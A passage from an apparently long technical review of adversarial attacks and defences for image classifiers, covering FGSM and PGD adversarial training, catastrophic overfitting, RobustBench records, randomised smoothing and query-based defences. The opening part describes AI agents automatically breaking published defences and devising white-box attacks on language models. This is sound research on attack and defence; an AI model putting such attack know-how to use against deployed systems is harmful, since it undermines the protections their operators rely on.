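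In the first version of the benchmark, published in March 2025, the agent used the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It got 31 of the 51 research defences running and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13, and PGD broke 11, or about 21% of the 51. In one failed attempt, an agent used a made-up gradient for the blocked step, equal to the sum of the image's pixels. When a defence had masked gradients that still allowed PGD to take steps, the agent never found the right fix.

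Some failures had more to do with software than with attack methods. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The exercises avoided many such problems. An older model, Sonnet 3.5, broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 of the 51 research defences.

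The four stages also steered the agents towards gradient attacks. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that gradient-free attacks alone can often break a defence, and an agent using them could skip the stage of making the code differentiable.

By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues had used a combination of agents to raise the best result to 37% of the research defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. Those models are now well over a year old, so current agents can probably break more.

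A perfect score may not be possible, because some defences provide real protection. AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of Mądry's CIFAR-10 network from 87.1% to 44.0%. That is just above half the original accuracy, so AutoAttack would not break the network by the benchmark's definition.

Agents have since begun to invent attacks as well as implement known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes such automated search as the minimum test for new defences, which challenges the view of Tramèr and colleagues that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The question remains open for image classifiers, because a defence may block the gradient in a way that no earlier attack has had to handle.

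## Does training on single-step attacks protect against the other families?

Adversarial training takes the least computation when the defender makes each training example with a single gradient step. Early versions made classifiers resist single-step attacks but gave almost no protection against iterative ones. Since 2020, versions with a random starting point have produced classifiers that also resist iterative and gradient-free attacks at moderate budgets. However, single-step training can suddenly fail, leaving a classifier that resists little except the attack used in training.

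### Training on FGSM examples

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on a mixed loss:

α · J(x, y) + (1 − α) · J(x + ε · sign(g), y)

The first term is the loss on the clean image and the second is the loss on its FGSM version. Setting α to 0.5 gives them equal weight. The defender recomputes the perturbations at every training step because the input gradient g changes with the network's parameters.

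In a deep network, the second term can be small even when a much more damaging perturbation exists, because FGSM only approximates the worst case.

On MNIST at ε = 0.25, training on single-step examples reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The newly trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM examples made on the original network. Both tests used single-step examples, so they do not show whether the network would resist an iterative attack.

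### Little protection against iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions and gave each a weight of 0.3. They made these versions with a step towards the least likely class instead of FGSM, and drew a random budget of up to 16 levels for each image because a network trained at one fixed budget resisted only that budget.

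The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3 at a budget of 16 levels.

| Attack | Without adversarial training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| BIM | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training on single-step attacks almost cancels their effect but gives no useful protection against iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues still expected some indirect protection against attackers without white-box access, because iterative examples had rarely transferred between their networks.

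### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, it classified 87.0% of attacked images correctly but only 76.6% of clean ones. An attack should not make images easier to classify, and Kurakin and colleagues attributed the result to an effect they called label leaking.

FGSM uses the true label to choose the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. Against the linear classifier of 3s and 7s described earlier, FGSM adds one pattern to every 3 and the opposite pattern to every 7. A network that recognises these patterns can identify the digit without using its shape.

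The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with the least-likely-class step, which does not use the true label. Accuracy was then 72.0% on attacked images and 77.3% on clean ones. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are less predictable. On Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network, at most 79 of 10,000 test images leaked their labels, so leaking explains little of the improvement there.

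### How training can weaken the attack

Label leaking cannot explain the 73.9% in the table, because that attack never used the true label. Tramèr and colleagues found another explanation, which is that single-step training lowers the loss at the one point the attack reaches. The loss there can be low because the network has no adversarial examples nearby, or because its gradient leads the attack to a harmless point. The second case is a form of gradient masking.

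They found the second in Kurakin and colleagues' network. A single-step attack reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The loss curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor guide to the loss further away. The loss had not become flat, since the network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's.

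An attacker can avoid a misleading gradient at the original input by taking a random step before computing the gradient. Suppose the input is a single number, and raising it by 1 would fool the classifier, but a tiny ripple in the loss reverses the gradient's sign at the starting point. FGSM lowers the number by 1 and fails. If a random step first raises the number by 0.5, past the ripple, the gradient has the correct sign and a second step of 0.5 succeeds.

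Tramèr and colleagues tested this on 10,000 ImageNet images, using half the budget for the random step. Both networks misclassify 22% of clean images.

| Attack (16/256 budget, least likely class) | Error, ordinary Inception v3 | Error, adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
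| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

An attack on the adversarially trained network works better when its first step is random than when that step follows the gradient. Transferred examples also cause more errors than a white-box single-step attack, which contradicts Kurakin and colleagues' expectation of indirect protection.

Examples made on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of examples made on the ordinary Inception v3. Adversarial training had therefore weakened the attack itself, as well as helping the network resist it.

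### Ensemble adversarial training

To prevent this, Tramèr and colleagues used a method they called ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the training examples from other networks whose parameters stay fixed. The network in training cannot affect those networks' gradients, so it cannot weaken those examples.

The table gives error rates for Inception ResNet v2. The last column shows the highest error rate across a set of single-step and iterative attacks, all transferred from networks not used in the training.

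| Training | No attack | White-box single step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Single-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Ensemble adversarial | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The method helps against transferred attacks but not against strong white-box attacks. Iterative attacks and the random-step attack caused about as many errors in models trained this way as in models given ordinary single-step adversarial training.

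The ensemble-trained network came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 defence competition, with 95.3% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues then published it, so competitors could attack it directly. A defence that randomly altered images before passing them to this network kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every submitted attack. The accuracy of the overall winner, a denoising method, fell to 11.8% against some attacks.

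In 2018, three networks with ensemble adversarial training mostly resisted Xie and colleagues' transfer attack. That result probably understates the present risk, because newer transfer attacks are far stronger on undefended networks.

### Random starts bring single-step training back

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that a small change could make FGSM training effective, after many researchers had dismissed it. They started each attack at a random point within the budget, took one step of 1.25ε, and clipped the result to the budget. They trained only on attacked images.

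Single-step training takes two backward passes per batch, one for the attack and one to update the network. Training with seven-step PGD takes eight. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
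| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

With a suitable step size, single-step training gives most of the robustness of PGD training in less than a fifth of the time. On ImageNet it took 12 hours and gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD attack at ε = 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255.

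Gradient masking could in principle explain such results, so Wong and colleagues also used an exact solver on small MNIST networks. After single-step training, the solver proved that 96.8% of test images would be classified correctly under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, compared with 96.7% after PGD training. These proofs also cover gradient-free attacks within that limit.

Tramèr and colleagues had tried training with a random step on MNIST, but their network was only 18.0% accurate under PGD. Wong and colleagues repeated that method with ten random seeds. Accuracy averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points, suggesting that some runs succeeded and others failed completely. Wong and colleagues' own version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

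### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the CIFAR-10 table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost nothing partway through training while accuracy under FGSM rises. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a collapse around epoch 23, when PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

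The one-value example used earlier for PGD shows how both can happen. The classifier is right at δ = 0 and δ = 1 but wrong halfway between them, and training with FGSM at ε = 1 tests only δ = 1.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found a similar pattern in a collapsed network trained at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was high for some FGSM step sizes and very low for others, such as 2/255. They call this epsilon overfitting.

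A defender can easily miss the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network's parameters at short intervals and found that the collapse took only 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11% over one 100-batch interval, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse, so a defender can miss it even with an iterative test if the test uses too few steps.

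### What causes the collapse?

Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM examples lack variety. Without a random start, FGSM moves every input value by the full ε, so the training examples never include smaller changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples after moving every value to the edge of its range. The network reached 50.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so smaller changes were not necessary. They argued that a random start helps mainly because it shortens the average perturbation, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. A random start with a step of 10/255 gives a perturbation about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Training with the 7/255 step and no random start gave 45.4% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start, and both runs stopped before any collapse.

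This explanation also fits the failure at a step of 16/255, because a step that large always ends at the edge of the budget and so removes the shortening. But the PGD experiment does not rule out that variety helps in single-step training, where the attack cannot correct its direction. Teymourian and colleagues found that varying the step size did help.

During the collapse, input gradients at nearby points stop pointing in similar directions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget, and it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. They reproduced the collapse in a network with one layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise, and removing it raised the similarity from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks.

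Other researchers have studied what the network learns. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports that adding a simple pattern linked to the label makes the collapse happen at smaller budgets. This suggests that the network may collapse because it relies on easy but fragile features instead of learning complex robust ones. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that collapsed networks have almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network overfits to a trigger pattern.

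Pan asks why training does not repair the damage. He moved a network's parameters in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its accuracy under PGD. Because the loss hardly changes along this line, training does almost nothing to move the parameters back.

### Remedies

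The simplest remedy is to test the network with PGD during training and stop when its accuracy under that attack drops. Wong and colleagues used this to make FGSM training work without a random start. The network reached 38.9% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.1% on clean inputs because training had ended early.

Random starts only postpone the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that they raised the largest workable budget on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, and accuracy was zero at 10/255. Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for disagreement between nearby gradients:

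1 − cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η)

Here η is a random change within the budget. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but training with it was about three times slower than with FGSM because the defender has to differentiate through the gradient.

Using noise may take less computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) suggests that training on noisy images might be enough without aligning gradients. N-FGSM, also from 2022, starts from stronger noise than Wong and colleagues used and does not clip the resulting perturbation to the budget.

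SORA, the method Teymourian and colleagues propose, adjusts the step size during training. It compares the slope of the loss along the attack direction before and after the step. If r is the second slope divided by the first, averaged over recent batches, the maximum step is

0.02 / (1 − r), capped at 2ε

A linear loss has r = 1, which allows the largest step. With r = 0.5 the maximum is about 10 brightness levels, and with r = 0 it is about 5. The method then changes each colour value by a random amount between zero and this maximum. Training already computes both gradients, so the method adds almost no computation.

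Pan lets the collapse begin and then reverses it. After each epoch, he measures PGD accuracy on 1,000 validation images, and if it is more than 8 points below its best, he resets the parameters to their running average. His training method collapsed in two of four runs without this check and in none of four with it. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by one epoch, and final accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

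### Cost and robustness in 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* compares more than twenty training methods with the same network and settings. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 and adds Pan's result from the same test. LIET removes label information from the training attack, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Standard deviation between runs | Training time |
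|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 0.3 | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% | 5.3 | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 0.4 | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 0.6 | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 50.0% | 0.2 | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 0.2 | 49 minutes |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 0.2 | 63 minutes |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 0.2 | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best on validation images. The single-step methods all use weight averaging, so a fair comparison requires PGD training to use it too. Without averaging, PGD training scores only 44.3%, and the single-step methods would seem to beat it easily.

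The best single-step methods match PGD training on CIFAR-10 in about half the training time, but they do not always do so on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT falls to 14.4%, while PGD training with averaging reaches 26.9%. Pan's method reaches 27.2%, but only after he changed the weights in its loss. With one weight left at its CIFAR-10 setting, it fell to 11.2%. The training times in the table do not include such tuning.

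Teymourian and colleagues tested methods without retuning them for each dataset. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, N-FGSM scored 1.9% under AutoAttack and SORA scored 35.5%. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, their scores were much closer, at 15.5% and 18.6%.

The Square Attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free component, found no adversarial examples for Pan's networks that the gradient attacks had missed. The networks' robustness at this budget therefore does not seem to depend on misleading gradients.

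## How well does training on iterative attacks hold against all three families?

Training on PGD examples makes a classifier harder for every kind of attacker to fool, but many inputs remain vulnerable. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 75% of images correctly under AutoAttack, while iterative attacks reduce an undefended network's accuracy to zero. Against adversarially trained networks, attackers with only queries or a surrogate usually succeed less often than white-box attackers.

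### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training inputs small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each input with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, while the defender solves the outer minimization. Training on FGSM examples fits the same formula but approximates the inner maximum with one step. PGD usually gets closer to that maximum.

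The formula does not depend on how an attacker finds δ. If the classifier is right at every point within the budget, FGSM, PGD, the Square Attack and transferred examples all fail. In practice, the defender lowers the loss only at the points PGD finds, so researchers still have to test the other attacks.

### One training step

With Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, the defender does the following for each batch of images:

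1. Add a random amount between −8 and +8 levels to every colour value.
2. Take seven PGD steps of 2 levels each, keeping the network's parameters fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, and its gradient with respect to the parameters.
4. Adjust the parameters to lower that loss, then go on to the next batch.

There is no need for restarts, because each image gets a new random starting point the next time it comes up.

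The third operation treats the attacked images as fixed, even though PGD would find slightly different ones after the parameters change. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions. Suppose two perturbations of an image cause losses of 2.0 and 1.4. After a small enough change to the parameters, the first will still cause the higher loss, so lowering its loss also lowers the maximum. This training doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because many neural networks aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Even so, the loss on attacked images fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

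Seven-step training takes eight backward passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training. Ten steps are now common, which takes eleven passes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that ten-step training needs nine times as much computation per batch as ordinary training. The ratio is below eleven probably because an attack step doesn't need the gradients for the parameters.

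The network also has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks on PGD examples, the networks predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn the task with ordinary training. A robust network's decision boundary must stay at least ε away from the images on both sides, which can make it much more complicated than one that only separates the images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers of a standard network ten times wider.

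### The first CIFAR-10 results

In the 2017 tests described earlier, the wide network's accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, both at ε = 8/255.

Mądry and colleagues also tested attacks transferred from other networks. Seven-step PGD left 50.0% accuracy when it used the network's own gradients and 64.2% when it used those of an independently trained copy. Examples made on a copy without adversarial training hardly worked, leaving 85.6% accuracy under FGSM and 86.0% under PGD.

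Three years later, AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy to 44.0%, less than two points below the original estimate. Training on iterative attacks therefore held up far better than most of the defences Athalye and colleagues examined.

### Attacks with only scores or labels

*RayS* (2020), which introduced the label-only attack of that name, compared attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained with the same method. The test used 1,000 images, a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255) and at most 40,000 queries per image.

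| Attack | Access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | White-box | 50.6% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 50.9% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 52.7% |
| RayS | Labels | 54.0% |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | 76.8% |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 85.1% |

With enough queries, an attacker who sees only labels does almost as well as one with full access. The label-only attack RayS fools the network on about 91% as many images as PGD does. Its results levelled off after about 10,000 iterations, so a higher limit would probably not have helped much.

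The Square Attack falls further short of AutoAttack when it has fewer queries. When Croce and Hein limited it to 5,000 queries, Mądry and colleagues' network kept nine points more accuracy than under AutoAttack.

### Why white-box attacks set the limit

An attacker with white-box access can run any query-based attack on a private copy of the network and test any transferred example on it. The best possible white-box attack therefore succeeds on every image where a weaker attacker could. If PGD training removes the adversarial examples around an image, neither white-box nor weaker attackers can succeed on that image.

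This limit applies to the best possible white-box attack, which may be stronger than the one a researcher runs. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the best gradient attack in AutoAttack left 90.6% accuracy, while the Square Attack left 88.6%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced accuracy to 88.25% by running the Square Attack 50 times on each image, with up to 20,000 queries per run. On another adversarially trained MNIST network, Chen and colleagues measured an 11.0% success rate for HopSkipJump with 50,000 queries and 7.4% for the white-box attack BIM.

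The gap can be much larger when a defender modifies the training method. Adversarial interpolation training, a variant from 2020, seemed to keep 75.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD. RayS reduced this to 46.9% using only predicted labels, and AutoAttack reduced it to 36.5% in Croce and Hein's tests. Networks with standard PGD training did better against both attacks, with 54.0% accuracy under RayS and 44.0% under AutoAttack.

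### Larger images and better surrogates

Query-based attacks fall further behind on ImageNet. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, attacked adversarially trained networks at ε = 4/255. The table shows attack success rates against an ordinary-sized network with standard adversarial training and against Swin-L, a large vision transformer that also had extensive pretraining and data augmentation.

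| Attack | What it uses | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | Full access | 43.8% | 26.0% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| SignFlip | Labels | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| TREMBA | Surrogates and queries | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| BASES | Surrogates and queries | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Momentum attack | One surrogate | 1.7% | 0.6% |

Cai and colleagues' BASES attack, which searches for the best weighting of several surrogate models, fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 81% of images at the same budget.

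The Square Attack achieves only about a third of AutoAttack's success rate here. Croce and Hein also found a large gap on another ImageNet network, where AutoAttack reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 27.6% and the Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, reduced it to 46.8%. Image size may explain part of this gap. A 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same number of queries covers much less of what the attacker could change.

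The very low transfer rates partly reflect the choice of surrogate, since all the surrogates in the table had ordinary training. When Djilani and colleagues added adversarially trained networks as surrogates, BASES's success rate against Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. Publishing robust networks therefore also gives attackers better surrogates. But the attacker has to guess how the target was trained, because robust surrogates reduced BASES's success rate against the undefended ResNet-50 from 81% to 18%.

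A defence that does well against AutoAttack can still do relatively badly against transfer attacks. One of the nine defended models in the study combined a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second under AutoAttack, but several transfer attacks fooled it more often than they fooled older networks with standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect the ordinary network is responsible, since it resembles the attackers' surrogates. A defence's white-box accuracy limits how often the weaker attacks can succeed against it, but defences can rank differently under those attacks than under white-box ones.

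### The RobustBench record

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in four settings. The leading entry in each setting was as follows.

| Test set and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

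The best CIFAR-10 result under ℓ∞ is now 31 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, but progress on the leaderboard has stalled. In July 2026, its newest entries were from 2024.

All four leaders use MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a network after adversarial training to remove small deviations of its internal features from their average values. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) found in *MeanSparse* that these deviations contribute little to ordinary accuracy but help carry adversarial perturbations through the network. The method raised the records from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet.

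The gains from MeanSparse need more scrutiny than gains from training alone. MeanSparse removes small deviations, so it has a flat region, as rounding does, and this could weaken the gradients that three of AutoAttack's four components follow. An attack designed for MeanSparse would better test how much of the improvement is real.

### Larger networks and generated images

The rest of the progress has come largely from scale. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now train on millions more from image generators. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also struggled to reproduce some of the leading methods exactly.

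Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effects of scale in more detail. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss with a formula of this form:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, measured by FID. Better images reduced the predicted loss, including the part that no amount of extra data could remove.

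The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. With good images, the two should grow at nearly the same rate, so if the defender doubles the computation, each should grow by a factor of about 1.4.

By this standard, the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it used. It had 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more data with the same computation, reached 71.59%. A larger run, which used 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then reached 73.71%, the record that MeanSparse later raised.

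Only one in eight training examples in the best runs was a real image. Another network trained only on generated images and still reached 71.7%.

### Is there a ceiling near 90%?

The same formula predicts that CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Getting close would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then used for AI training. Their record run used roughly a billionth as many operations.

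The researchers then checked whether people could do better than their best network, which AutoAttack had fooled on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images. Assuming people would label all the other attacked images correctly, average human accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%.

Some of the failures were hardly mistakes, because the attack had changed what the picture seemed to show. By changing each colour value by up to 8 levels, an attack on a robust network can make a horse in a small picture no longer look like a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the attacked images invalid for this reason. Excluding them raises the network's accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

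The two estimates near 90% support each other, but both are rough because one extrapolates far beyond any training run and the other depends on three people who worked on the project. The invalid images are stronger evidence that a perfect score is unattainable, because the benchmark counts the original label as correct even when the attack has changed what the picture appears to show.

### Other norms and larger budgets

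PGD training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained on changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, also seemed accurate under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. Much of that apparent resistance came from gradient masking, which the Square Attack later exposed. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, an attacker can turn six black pixels completely white, a far larger change to each pixel than the network saw in training.

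Protection also fades when perturbations exceed the training budget. The MNIST network's accuracy fell sharply for perturbations slightly larger than 0.3. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table of query-based attacks, RayS found the decision boundary at an average distance of 0.038, which is less than 10 brightness levels and only about two more than the budget.

Training against ever larger perturbations can't solve this. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label from that.

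### The loss of clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training, about eight points higher than with adversarial training. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found average accuracy losses of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure was available for the exact one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 was 14.0 points, and the other two figures hardly changed.

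Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an undefended network gets 95.2% of clean images right and no attacked ones, while the adversarially trained network gets 87.3% and 45.8%. If p is the share of inputs that an attacker has altered, the two make equally many mistakes when

95.2 × (1 − p) = 87.3 × (1 − p) + 45.8 × p

The solution is p ≈ 0.15, so the robust network makes fewer mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 15% of the inputs. The threshold is about 7% when the current CIFAR-10 leader is compared with the best ordinary classifier, at 99.5%. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. The threshold is lower if an error caused by an attacker does more harm than an ordinary one, as it may in fraud or malware detection.

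### Robust overfitting

PGD training can also run too long, so that accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020 and showed that stopping early prevents most of the damage. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, it sets in gradually and does not reduce accuracy under PGD to zero.

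Their network kept 53.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network, though the two networks also differed in other ways. Training on generated images should reduce the problem too, because a network that sees most images only once has little chance to memorise them.

### Tested and proved robustness

The 75.28% on RobustBench is an upper limit on that network's true robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed where others failed. Certified accuracy is a lower limit that holds against attacks from all three families. It is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which a proof rules out every adversarial example within the budget.

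An exact solver can produce such proofs for small MNIST networks but needs too much computation for large ones. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, also works with large networks because it uses only their labels. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input and returns the label the network gives most often.

If a classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat", that share can fall only gradually as an attacker shifts the photograph, because a slight shift leaves most of the same noisy copies possible.

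It falls fastest if the decision boundary is flat and the attacker moves straight towards it. On a bell curve, 90% of the probability lies on one side of a point 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, so the flat boundary would be 1.28σ from the photograph. Once the attacker has moved that far, only half the copies get the label "cat", and another label can win. This gives the guaranteed radius

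R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is the probability of the most common label and Φ⁻¹ converts it into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64 in the ℓ2 norm. Within it, FGSM, PGD, query-based attacks and transferred examples all fail to change the label.

The defender has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 900 out of 1,000 are labelled "cat", a cautious estimate of p at 99.9% confidence is about 0.87, and the radius shrinks to about 0.55. Even if all 1,000 agree, the radius is only about 1.23. A larger σ would increase the radius if p stayed the same, but noisier pictures are harder to classify, so p usually falls.

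Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This can't be compared directly with the 62.12% on RobustBench, which is a tested figure for a different norm.

An ℓ2 radius also gives little protection against small changes to every pixel. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of just under 3 levels to every colour value. The usual budget of 8 levels can produce an ℓ2 change of 1.74, and covering that with σ = 0.5 would require about 99.97% of the noisy copies to agree. On a 224 × 224 colour image, a radius of 0.64 covers less than half a level per value, so changing every value by one level falls outside the guarantee.

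## Can a defender stop gradient-free attacks by watching or altering its answers?

A defender can alter the answers that a query-based attacker relies on and record who sent each query. Altering the scores can cut the Square Attack's success rate from nearly 100% to between about 30% and 60% without changing any label. Using the query record, a defender can detect many attacks within a few dozen queries. But altered scores do not hinder an attacker who uses only labels, and attackers have found ways to disguise their queries. Neither method affects an attacker who has the classifier's parameters or a good surrogate.

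### Adding noise

The Square Attack keeps a change to the image if the change lowers the margin. Suppose a change lowers the margin by 0.01, and the defender adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every margin. The difference between two noisy margins then has a standard deviation of 0.07, so the attacker gets the comparison wrong 44% of the time. The attacker may also store a margin that looks low only because of the noise, and then reject real improvements because they look worse than the stored value.

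The defender can add noise to the input, to the logits or inside the network. Each kind of noise sometimes changes the label, which reduces accuracy. *Random Logit Scaling* compares these defences on an ImageNet ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, with up to 10,000 queries per image. Noise lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points, and the Square Attack still succeeded on 75% to 88% of images.

An attacker who knows about the noise can repeat each query and average the answers. Against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 defended with mild input noise, the Square Attack's success rate rose from 57% with one query per trial change to 83% with ten.

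### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* introduces a defence that multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number, with a new number for each query. This preserves the order of the classes, so the predicted label doesn't change.

Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 1 logit, a margin of 0.46. The attacker finds a change that reduces the lead to 0.9 and the true margin to 0.42. If m is 0.5 for the first query and 5 for the second, the attacker sees the margin rise from 0.24 to 0.98 and discards the change.

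The table shows attack success rates on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The last two columns are for m from 0.5 to 10 and m from 0.5 to 1,000.

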